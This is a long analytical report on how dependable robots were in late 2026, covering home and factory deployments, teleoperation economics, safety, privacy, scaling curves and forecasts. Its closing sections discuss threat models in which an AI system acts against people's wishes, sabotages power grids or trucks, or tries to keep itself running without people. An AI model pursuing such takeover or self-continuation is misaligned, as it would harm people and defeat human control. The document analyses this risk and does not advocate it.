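So far, the published evidence that skills carry over from one station to the next is mixed. When Xiaomi's robots had reached 98% on the nuts, they were at 90% on the two newer jobs, a failure rate five times as high. AgiBot's copies of its first station took one to two weeks instead of four months, which is much faster for a company that wants many identical stations. But a copy has the same task and probably much the same layout, so this is weak evidence about a factory that makes something else. Lou warned that a robot trained on one material may struggle with one it has never handled.

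Rivière and Denain argue that this weakness is acceptable in some factories and warehouses, because the owner can design the site around the robot and keep it stable. It matters much more on a construction site, where the surroundings change as work proceeds. A direct test would be to take a policy that works well in one factory, install it without further training in another factory with a similar job, and count every intervention from the first hour. None of the deployments described here included such a test.

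In Xiaomi's other November trial, a wheeled robot tidied the shared rooms of an apartment building for the company's employees. It swept crumbs off a table, straightened cushions and put away cups and magazines, completing more than 50 small jobs in three rooms during a single 32-minute take. The rooms had no fixtures or barriers, but they were not new to the model. According to 量子位, Xiaomi had trained it to recognise more than 1,000 everyday objects and had collected hundreds of hours of data for the project, including teleoperation on site and moments when people pushed the robot or took over from it.

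## Robots in customers' homes and the people who help them remotely

By late 2026 several companies were taking orders for home robots, but little published evidence showed robots working for ordinary customers. The best-known product is 1X's humanoid NEO, which comes with remote human help.

### What 1X promised and what has arrived

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. The rental requires a six-month commitment, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). At the launch, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised that from its first day NEO would open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. For a chore NEO does not know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot remotely.

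The launch announcement also says an owner can start laundry folding with a click or a spoken command. But the product page, 1X's *NEO*, uses laundry as its example of a job for an Expert and getting the door as its example of autonomy. Neither document gives a figure for how much of NEO's work the Experts would do.

Reporters who tried NEO in 2025 mostly saw the Experts' work. In the *Wall Street Journal* test, the operator used the robot to put forks in a dishwasher, wipe a table, fold a sweater and fetch water from a refrigerator, according to an October 2026 article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра. When the hosts of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* tried NEO, it lost its balance and could not pick an object up from the floor, and a person had to finish the tasks.

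These tests are now more than a year old. Token Runner quotes Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, as writing at the time that "we hope to ship a mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026". In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced a model trained on internet video and then on robot data, which it said let NEO attempt tasks with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places. The software customers receive may therefore be much better than what the reporters saw, but a company announcement is weak evidence of that.

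1X's factory in Hayward, California, can make 10,000 home robots in its first year, and the company wants to make more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. The first robots went to 1X's research laboratory and to internal home testing, according to a press release that ohsem.me reposted. The target for the first private deliveries is the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

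On November 3, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. The home use he described involved only a detached head, a factory reject that 1X's chief designer had filmed choosing a movie on a television. Public evidence of NEO's housework still comes from the company and a few reporters, not from owners.

### Other robots for sale or hire

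Weave Robotics opened preorders in July 2026 for its Isaac 1, a robot meant to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. It costs $7,999, or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). Weave expected to begin deliveries late that year. Elon Musk now expects deliveries of Tesla's Optimus in late 2027. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that he blamed the delay on the hands, durability and AI.

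Preorders have misled people about home robots before. According to 凤凰网科技, the maker of Laundroid, a $16,000 Japanese laundry-folding machine, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and FoldiMate appeared repeatedly at the CES trade show but never reached customers.

Some households can already pay for robot cleaning without owning a robot. Gatsby, a San Francisco company that uses other manufacturers' robots, has charged $150 per apartment cleaning since May 2026 (Hart, 2026, *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*). Paid visits are evidence of demand, but they don't show how much of the cleaning a person did or directed. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that start-ups are only beginning to test humanoids for home use and that experts expect wider adoption to take years.

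Loki Robotics runs robots in buildings for eight-hour shifts and uses teleoperation for unusual cases, but the length of a shift doesn't measure how often the robots need help. X Square Robot has placed robots in homes in China, but the number of homes means little without knowing how many hours the robots work and how much help they get.

### How many robots one person can help

Suppose a robot needs ten minutes of a remote operator's time for every hour it works. An operator has 60 minutes to give, so the largest number of robots one operator could support is

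$$N_{\max} = \frac{60}{m} = \frac{60}{10} = 6$$

where *m* is the minutes of help per robot per hour. Tommoro's packing humanoid, which needed about 26 interventions an hour, would reach ten minutes if each one took 23 seconds.

Six robots per operator would work only if the calls for help never overlapped. If robots call at random and the calls vary in length, some robots will have to wait while the operator helps another. Queueing theory gives the share of time in which no robot needs the operator as

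$$P_0 = \left[\sum_{k=0}^{N}\frac{N!}{(N-k)!}\,r^{k}\right]^{-1}$$

where *N* is the number of robots and *r* is the time a robot spends being helped divided by the time it works alone, here 10/50, or 0.2. The other quantities follow from this one:

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Minutes each robot waits per hour | Total work done, compared with one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
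| 1 | 17% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 32% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 47% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 60% | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 11.5 | 4.8 |

When one operator covers six robots, each robot spends almost a fifth of its time waiting for help. If a typical call takes two minutes, a robot in a group of six waits almost three minutes for an answer, compared with about 45 seconds in a group of three. The delay hardly matters if the robot is holding a towel, but it does if a tap is running. Households also tend to want chores done at the same times of day, so a company has to hire enough operators for its busiest hour.

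The calculation also assumes that robots call for help and that nobody needs to watch them between calls. A company that wants someone to watch each robot continuously in case it hurts a child needs one operator per robot, however rarely the operators step in.

Help on this scale determines whether a rental can make money. Suppose an operator costs $20 an hour and a household wants an hour of chores a day. Full teleoperation would cost about $600 a month, which is more than NEO's $499 rent even before 1X pays for the robot. Ten minutes of help per hour would cost $100 a month if operators were always busy, or about $210 if each operator covered three robots and was idle when none needed help.

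The number of robots per remote operator is a better measure of autonomy than a list of finished chores. NEO finished several chores for the *Wall Street Journal*, but it had an operator to itself. If one operator were shared among 50 robots, a video of the same chores would look identical, but the AI would be controlling each robot nearly all the time.

A company could still make the ratio look better by choosing easy chores, leaving stuck robots to wait, or relying on the customer to pick up whatever the robot drops. To interpret the ratio, readers therefore also need to know how much work the robot completed, how long it waited and how often the household intervened. According to IT之家, Sunday proposed a reporting standard called Solve in July 2026, under which companies would state which tasks a robot can do, where they tested it, and how much extra training or human help it needs in a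 new place.

### What Memo's figures imply

Sunday has come closest to publishing such a ratio, reporting that Memo worked without teleoperation for 99.8% of task time in customers' homes. 周 adds that the average intervention lasted less than three minutes and that no robot had a hardware failure. Sunday calls this the largest deployment yet of robots handling objects in homes.

At the folding speed Sunday measured in July, Memo would have taken about 70 hours to fold the 1,860 garments it handled in those homes, and operators would have been in control for about eight minutes of that time. Interventions averaged less than three minutes, so there would have been at least three. Exactly three would mean one about every 23 hours of folding. If interventions lasted only 30 seconds, there would have been about 17, or one every four hours. Either rate is far better than any published for NEO.

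If robots need teleoperation only 0.2% of the time, one operator could in theory support up to 500 of them. Sunday has not demonstrated anything close to that, because 70 hours across 20 homes is about three and a half hours per home, and the teleoperation figure does not count anyone who may have been watching. At July's failure rate, Memo would have failed on about 17 of the 1,860 garments, but bad folds that nobody corrected remotely would not lower the 99.8% autonomy figure.

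Sunday's robot also did only one chore, and it was one of the safest. A commenter on the company's announcement asked whether the robot could iron or make a bed. The roboticist Ayanna Howard told Business Insider that a home robot needs to do enough useful tasks before consumers will want it. This helps explain why 1X sells help from remote Experts, who let NEO attempt a wide range of chores before its policy has learned them. Sunday instead waited until its robot could do one chore reliably.

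### Children, glass and falling robots

Matei Ciocarlie, a roboticist at Columbia University, calls the home the "ultimate unstructured environment", according to 凤凰网科技. Children and pets are a large part of the reason. A factory can fence off a robot, but in a home a toddler can walk up behind a robot that is carrying a knife to the dishwasher.

1X has tried to make NEO's body less dangerous. The robot weighs much less than most humanoids, has a soft covering and has no gaps at its joints that could catch a finger. Its hands can sense touch and control their force, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) argues that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. For example, a hand that can hold a wine glass gently can still break it if the policy misjudges where the glass is.

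1X's product page lists a head injury criterion below 250 for NEO. This measure comes from car-crash testing, where US rules allow up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man. The result is reassuring about the impact 1X tested, but the page does not describe that impact. A robot that falls on someone could do much more harm than one that bumps into them. At its walking speed of 1.4 meters a second, the 30-kilogram robot has about 29 joules of kinetic energy. If it toppled and its center of mass dropped 80 centimeters, it would release about 235 joules, eight times as much.

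Cutting the power in an emergency makes most machines safer, but a legged robot without power collapses onto anyone beneath it. The international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, was first published in 2014. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, design them out where possible, add protective measures and warn users about the remaining risks. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, but that standard covers industrial robots. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

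Evidence about injuries is sparse, partly because so few robots have worked in homes. In November 2025 Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that its robots could fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Short trials can't establish how often robots injure people. Even if Memo hurt nobody in its 70 hours, that would be compatible with a rate of one injury every 23 hours. At a rate of one injury every 100,000 hours, 10,000 robots each working an hour a day would cause one every ten days.

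Remote operators might prevent some of these injuries. The chief executive of Zeroth, another home-robot company, told *The Verge* that teleoperation in the home would be necessary for safety. An operator can recognise a situation that is new to the policy, but only if they are already watching or the robot alerts them in time. If the internet connection is lost, the operator cannot help.

### A camera that an employee can look through

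NEO has two wide-angle cameras and four microphones, and it can connect over WiFi or 5G. Børnich has said that the first buyers must accept that a 1X employee may see them and their homes through the cameras. According to Компьютерра, an operator connects only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time, and a ring on the robot's head lights up during a session. Owners can also choose rooms the robot will never enter and have the faces of people around it blurred, according to The Robot Report.

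These controls deal with the most obvious intrusion, but it is the owner who gives permission, and a guest, a cleaner or a child has not agreed to anything. Blurring faces still leaves a letter on the table or the label on a medicine bottle readable. The owner can drive NEO from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset, so an intruder who stole the account could move the robot around the house, see through its camera and use its hands.

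### Whether help today reduces help tomorrow

The makers respond that remote help is temporary. Each session with an Expert produces a recording of a chore in a real home, which becomes training data. Børnich said that 1X could not improve the product without customers' data. Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, written for investors, predicts that operators will move from doing the work to handling exceptions. Компьютерра compares the arrangement to the way Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, and points out that NEO's first buyers are paying to have their homes used for training.

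Training robots on their remote operators' corrections works. ARMADA needed much less help after two rounds of this training, and π\*0.6 improved in a similar way. But Sunday's results weaken the claim that home robots have to learn in customers' homes under remote control. Its robot, Memo, learned to fold mainly from people wearing sensor gloves and from practice on Sunday's robots, and it needed very little teleoperation when it reached its first customers. The gloves may work less well for chores that involve walking or heavy lifting, where a person's body differs more from the robot's.

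Corrections also become scarcer as a robot improves. A robot that needs ten minutes of help an hour produces 167 hours of corrections in 1,000 hours of work, while one that needs help at Memo's rate produces two hours. Removing the last failures therefore takes a large fleet or deliberate practice on the rare cases.

A drop in the number of operators would not be enough to confirm the makers' argument, because owners may stop asking for the chores that go badly. A company could instead publish the minutes of remote help per hour for a fixed list of chores each month, with separate figures for each new group of households in its first week. If the first-week figure keeps falling, the robot is learning something that carries over to homes it has never seen. To test whether customers' recordings cause the improvement, the company could train one model with them and one without, then compare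 them in new homes, much as Figure did with its videos of people.

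## How soon robots could work dependably, and what that means for AI's power to act

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain assessed for Epoch AI how well robots could do 14 jobs. They considered whichever machine did each job best, whether or not it looked human, and placed the job at one of five levels:

| Level | What robots had shown | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Fragments of the job | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | – |
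| Significant limits in the lab | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | – |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the abilities, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | – |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | – | – | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
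| Production deployment | Proven commercial value | Picking and placing varied items | – | Inspecting pipes and seabeds underwater |

Every navigation job had reached at least the pilot stage, but no household job had. Rivière and Denain attribute this to how much error each job allows. An error of 10 centimeters is harmless when a robot is crossing a room but not when it is reaching for a glass.

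### Placements that later results have changed

Laundry is the strongest candidate to move up a stage. Sunday's robot folded clothes in 20 customers' homes in the fall of 2026, which fits the definition of a pilot. Rivière and Denain suggested that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. Sunday's robot has exceeded 90% reliability at folding in the company's tests, but no company has published comparable results for cleaning.

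Epoch kept package sorting at the laboratory level because it knew of no real deployment. Figure's robots have since nearly matched a person's pace, but the rating may have been too low even when Epoch made it. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages in warehouses and postal facilities. His 2025 paper, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, reports that they had handled more than 100 million packages in four years. Ambi's machines may not do every step in Epoch's version of the job, but they do much of it for paying customers.

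Figure's trials in rented homes confirmed that bed-making and tidying skills carry over to unfamiliar rooms, but success rates of 67% and 40% are too low to justify a higher level. Jobs that need precision show less sign of progress. GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt to insert a plug, an easier task than connecting cables inside a cramped computer case.

### What the scaling curves measure

Figure argues that more data will fix most of the remaining failures. It trained models on 1, 2, 4 and 8 times a base amount of human video, keeping the model's size, the task data and the evaluation the same. 极客公园 reports that the error in predicting the next movement fell with every doubling. Figure used the three smaller runs to predict the error of the largest and missed by only 0.54% of the range over which the error had varied, but this tested the prediction only one doubling ahead.

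The robotics start-up Generalist AI had made a similar claim in November 2025. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the relationship as

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where *L* is the prediction error after fine-tuning on a task, *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*<sub>c</sub> and *α*<sub>D</sub> are constants fitted to that task. If *α*<sub>D</sub> were 0.1, for example, each doubling of the data would cut the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. The formula also lets the error fall toward zero forever, which can't be quite right. If a person could pick up a mug from either side, no model can always predict which side the person will choose.

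Generalist AI also measured success rates on real robots in blind comparisons. More pretraining raised success rates, but the highest, up to 99% in some cases, came from models that had also trained on more than 550 hours of task-specific data. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. Larger models need more computing power, however, which is scarce on a robot. The company's follow-up, *GEN-1*, defines mastery as a combination of reliability, speed and improvisation, none of which prediction error measures directly.

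Data variety matters as well as quantity. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* describes experiments by Fanqi Lin and colleagues with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials. Performance rose steadily with the number of different places and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same setting eventually added little. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that human video helped their robots only after pretraining on sufficiently varied robot data. A company could therefore double its video collection and gain little if the new video repeats the old or the model lacks something else it needs.

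### Why the curves don't give a date

Prediction error is an average over every moment of a recording, but a chore usually fails at one or two moments. A robot that issues 50 commands a second and takes 80 seconds to fold a towel issues 4,000 commands. If gripping the corner takes half a second, only 25 of those commands are for the grip. A model could therefore get much better at gripping corners with hardly any change in its average error, or lower its average error without gripping corners any better.

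The error is also measured on recordings in which a person made the earlier movements. A robot working alone has to continue from its own mistakes, which may leave the towel in a position that no recording contains.

To predict a date, Figure would need to know how success rates rise with the amount of data. It has published success rates for only two amounts: none, which gave about 9%, and the full collection, which gave 56%. Many different curves pass through two points. Suppose that each doubling of the data removes a fixed share *c* of the remaining failures. Going from 56% to 99.9% means cutting the failure rate from 44% to 0.1%, a factor of 440, so the number of doublings required is

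$$n = \frac{\ln 440}{-\ln(1-c)}$$

| Failures removed by each doubling | Success rate with 100 times the data | Doublings needed for 99.9% | Years needed, at two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 96% | 17.1 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 90% | 27.3 | 13.6 |

Figure says it is on a path to 100 times its current scale. At that scale, the robots would succeed at least 90% of the time in all three cases, which would look very impressive. But counting from September 2026, they would not reach 99.9% until early 2031 in the best case and 2040 in the worst.

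In the worst case, collecting more human video would not be enough to reach 99.9%. Figure's app receives about as much video as 1,800 people could record around the clock, and doubling that rate 27.3 times would require about 290 billion people.

Other methods could bring the date forward. Sunday got better results from a carefully selected eighth of its data than from an unselected half, and Physical Intelligence roughly halved failures on hard tasks by letting robots practice. Mechanical faults could push the date back. If worn parts alone spoil one chore in 500, more data can't raise the success rate above 99.8%.

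### The makers' forecasts

According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang believe that humanoids will replace factory workers or even perform surgery "within a few short years". The target dates for some of Musk's more specific forecasts have already arrived. In July 2024 he wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoids working in its own factories in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026.

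Neither happened on time. Musk admitted in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet doing useful production work. According to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, Tesla announced in October that production had begun in Fremont, California, but gave no figures for output, orders or sales. Musk now expects to supply other companies around the end of 2027, a date that has slipped by one to two years in a little over two years. 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, reports that he also expects to need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week, and that parts of the design are still changing. Lambert notes that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems.

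Brett Adcock's forecast for Figure was more modest. Lifeboat Foundation's *Figure sets humanoid robot home trials after shunning OpenAI brain* reports that he planned to start testing the company's robots in homes in late 2025. Figure's published home success rates date from September 2026 and are for a newer robot in rented houses. A company can begin home testing long before its robots are reliable, so meeting the 2025 date would be weak evidence of reliability.

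Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave a more testable forecast in September 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median estimate for robots running a household by themselves was about five years, or around 2030. Laundry is roughly on schedule for that, but Epoch judged cooking and kitchen cleaning to be much further behind, and a robot that runs a household has to do all three.

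### The sceptics' forecasts

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects a much longer wait. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicted in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he added that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

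Brooks's main argument concerns touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, and robots trained on video learn nothing from what those receptors sense. Brooks points out that speech recognition, image labeling and language models all built on existing ways of recording and transmitting information. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch. He describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

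But she did light the match, and a robot that takes four times as long as a person can still be useful. Later results have also weakened the argument that cameras aren't enough. Physical Intelligence's robots, using only cameras, succeeded about half the time on the challenge tasks designed by Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes at length. Touch would matter more for jobs where a camera can't see the object, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag.

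Some of Brooks's supporting claims have dated quickly. In January 2026 he listed 12 obstacles that humanoid makers were ignoring, including batteries that lasted minutes and robots that could not recharge themselves. Figure's robot at BMW now works four to five hours on a charge, and one of Xiaomi's left to recharge itself during its eight-hour shift. Other obstacles on the list remain. For example, a falling robot is dangerous, and robots cannot support an elderly person who is walking. His forecast about hands has nine years left, and "pathetic" is too vague to score easily. His forecast about profitable use is easier to check, but companies would have to publish their costs. Brooks also has a stake in the outcome, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoids for investment.

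Goldberg estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data. He wrote that at the current rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

The rate was soon outdated. By November 2025 Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years, and was adding more than a year's worth every week. Figure's app now receives 4.9 years of human video a day. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of video would take 56 years. At 100 times that pace, it would take about seven months.

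Goldberg would not count an hour of human video as an hour of robot data, since computers can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. Helix 2.5 shows that such video helps anyway. Robots also may not need as much data as language models, since Sunday's robot learned to fold clothes with far less. The data gap is therefore of little use for predicting when a robot will master one chore, though it is a better reason to doubt that a robot will soon master all of them.

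Goldberg did not mean his 100,000 years literally. He expects general-purpose robots eventually, and recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering in robots that already do paid work. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and people help them, but in four years they have produced 22 years of data. This approach suits package sorting well but is harder to follow in homes, where few robots do paid work yet.

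### The driverless-car comparison

Driverless cars also began with impressive demonstrations and then had to work among the public. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Many people first took the idea seriously in 2007, when the US defense research agency DARPA held a contest for driverless cars on mock city streets. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 33 years after the talk and 13 years after the contest. By August 2026 Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

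These intervals can support almost any forecast for robots, depending on the starting point. A computer-controlled arm at MIT stacked blocks in 1961, so robot hands have already taken about twice as long as driverless cars. Counting 13 years from π0's release in October 2024 gives 2037, but there is no strong reason to treat π0 as the equivalent of the DARPA contest.

Driverless cars can still depend on human help. On December 20, 2025, a power outage darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

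Home robots that rely on remote operators could fail in the same way. A company might hire one operator for every few robots, assuming that requests for help arrive at random, but an internet outage or a bad software update could make thousands of robots need help at once.

Robots have an easier task than self-driving cars in some respects. A car can kill someone within a second of a mistake, while a robot that drops a towel can pick it up. Robots can also work behind a factory fence long before people trust them around children, so their makers can earn money at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable on a road.

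In other respects their task is harder. A driver steers, accelerates and brakes while trying not to touch anything, but a robot hand has many joints and works by touching things. Driving is also one job, whereas a household has dozens. Car companies also started with dependable vehicles whose human drivers could collect data on ordinary trips. According to 胡, Musk acknowledged that Optimus has no such fleet. Tesla plans to make up for this with an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practice tasks. The body is also unfinished, and 易 reports that the hand is the most difficult part of a machine with about 10,000 components.

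### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers as well as an adult, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and people find it hard because they are not especially good at it.

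The paradox is still visible in late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, controlling a simulated humanoid, could add on an abacus far more reliably than it could load a dishwasher. Generalist AI's billion-parameter models stopped improving, an effect researchers had already seen in language models about a hundredth of that size. The company suggests that the paradox may explain this difference in size. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two kinds of model learn from very different data.

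Robots may not yet be dependable mainly because training data for them is scarce, in which case progress could be quick once companies collect it. But if movement inherently takes more computation than reasoning, the processors that fit on a robot may limit it for a long time. The large gains that Figure and Sunday got from pretraining favor the data explanation, though both may be partly right.

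### The argument that weak robots limit AI

Some people conclude that AI systems will have limited power over the world for as long as robots remain unreliable. The argument has four premises:

1. Large and lasting changes to the world take physical work, such as building power plants, repairing machines and moving goods.
2. An AI system can get physical work done only through machines or through people.
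3. Machines can't do enough of this work without people to set them up, rescue them and repair them.
4. People can refuse to help.

If these claims are all true, even a brilliant AI system would need people's cooperation. That could limit how fast AI transforms the economy. It could also protect people from an AI system that acted against their wishes, since its machines would break down once people stopped maintaining them.

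Robots' need for human help would stop limiting their economic use long before it stopped protecting against AI acting without people's cooperation. Suppose 1,000 robots each need one minute of human help an hour. Seventeen people could provide it, so the need for help would hardly slow the economy. But if those 17 people walked out and nobody replaced them, the robots would stop one after another.

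Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic limit to last. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, and that adoption takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think people can keep control by deciding how much power to give AI systems, however intelligent the systems become.

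Brooks draws a similar conclusion about speed from history. He argues that electrification, air travel and shipping containers each needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people always think their own time is different. But he also notes in his scorecard that SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, far faster than he had foreseen.

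Some robot makers promise even faster progress. Brooks mentions a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. To reach that number from the 15,000 humanoids that AgiBot had made by June 2026, the total would have to more than quadruple every year.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought argue for much faster change in "The Industrial Explosion" (2025). They suppose that AI can already do all the thinking needed to run an economy. At first it would direct human workers, which they estimate could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work, and they and their factories could build a second set of robots and factories in about a year.

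Their first stage requires people who are willing to follow an AI system's instructions, not good robots, and most people will do ordinary work if someone pays them. According to Brooks, Waymo already pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a car door that a passenger left open. People's ability to refuse is a weak safeguard if they see nothing wrong with the work or don't know what it is for.

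Their second stage depends on robots that can build and repair factories, and published results are still far from showing that. Xiaomi's robots, for example, sorted panels at a station that people had prepared for them. Even if the number of humanoids doubled every year once growth started, going from 15,000 to a billion would take about 16 years. It would take six or seven years from 11 million, which is the yearly capacity Tesla eventually wants from its two production lines.

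The disagreement is only partly about robots. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that businesses and governments will hand over decisions quickly, while Hadshar and Davidson ask what would happen after AI had taken over the thinking. Better robots would make that later stage more plausible, but would not determine how fast people adopted them.

### Ways around weak robots

Businesses can change the work to suit the robot, and this has often succeeded where imitating human hands has not. Companies increasingly ship goods in soft packages, for example, partly because suction grippers handle them well. According to Rivière and Denain, Staples Canada replaced the conveyors with robots at its largest fulfillment center, which handles nearly half of its online orders nationwide. Brooks observes that humanoids appeal mainly because they would make such changes unnecessary.

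Redesigning the workplace helps much less with construction and repair, because a company can't plan where a pipe will burst the way it can plan a warehouse around its robots. Rivière and Denain note that most robots on building sites do a single step, such as bricklaying or surveying. So the premise that machines need people is weakest for routine production and strongest for building and repairing the machines themselves.

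Some physical work doesn't require dexterity. Thousands of driverless trucks haul ore in remote mines with little supervision, and other vehicles inspect cables on the seabed. An AI system in control of such machines could move a great deal of material, though it would still need someone to change a tire. An AI system could also do a great deal of damage, because neither crashing a truck nor shutting down a power grid through its computers takes dexterity. Robots' limited dexterity therefore offers little protection against sabotage, but more against an AI system that tried to keep itself running without people.

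General-purpose models are closing part of the gap in handling objects. When Anthropic had language models supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA), the combination usually did worse than the VLA alone, although the best supervisors came close to matching it and helped on tasks it could not do by itself. SenseTime's combination of GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 did much better than either model alone, but only in a simulation that paused while Astra computed.

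AI could also speed up the development of robots, even if it never controls one. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data. Shi Ye, a robotics researcher and founder quoted by 母, says such models can automate more of the work of collecting data and training robots. Shen Yujun, the chief scientist of a robotics company in the Ant group, argues in the same article that the industry overestimates how important it is to train models and underestimates how hard it is to make a whole robot system work.

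Shen's point limits how much faster AI can make the process. If a share *s* of development time goes to work that AI makes *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If software takes half of a robot's development time and AI makes that half ten times faster, development speeds up only 1.8 times. Even if the software work took no time at all, development would be only twice as fast. To exceed that, AI would also have to speed up the design, manufacture and testing of hardware.

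A large fleet can shorten some of that testing. If 10,000 robots in Tesla's academy each practiced for 20 hours a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours would appear about twice a day, and engineers could start fixing it immediately. Testing for wear is harder to speed up. Engineers can estimate a hand's lifetime by straining it harder than normal use would, but confirming that it lasts 10,000 hours in ordinary work would still take more than a year.
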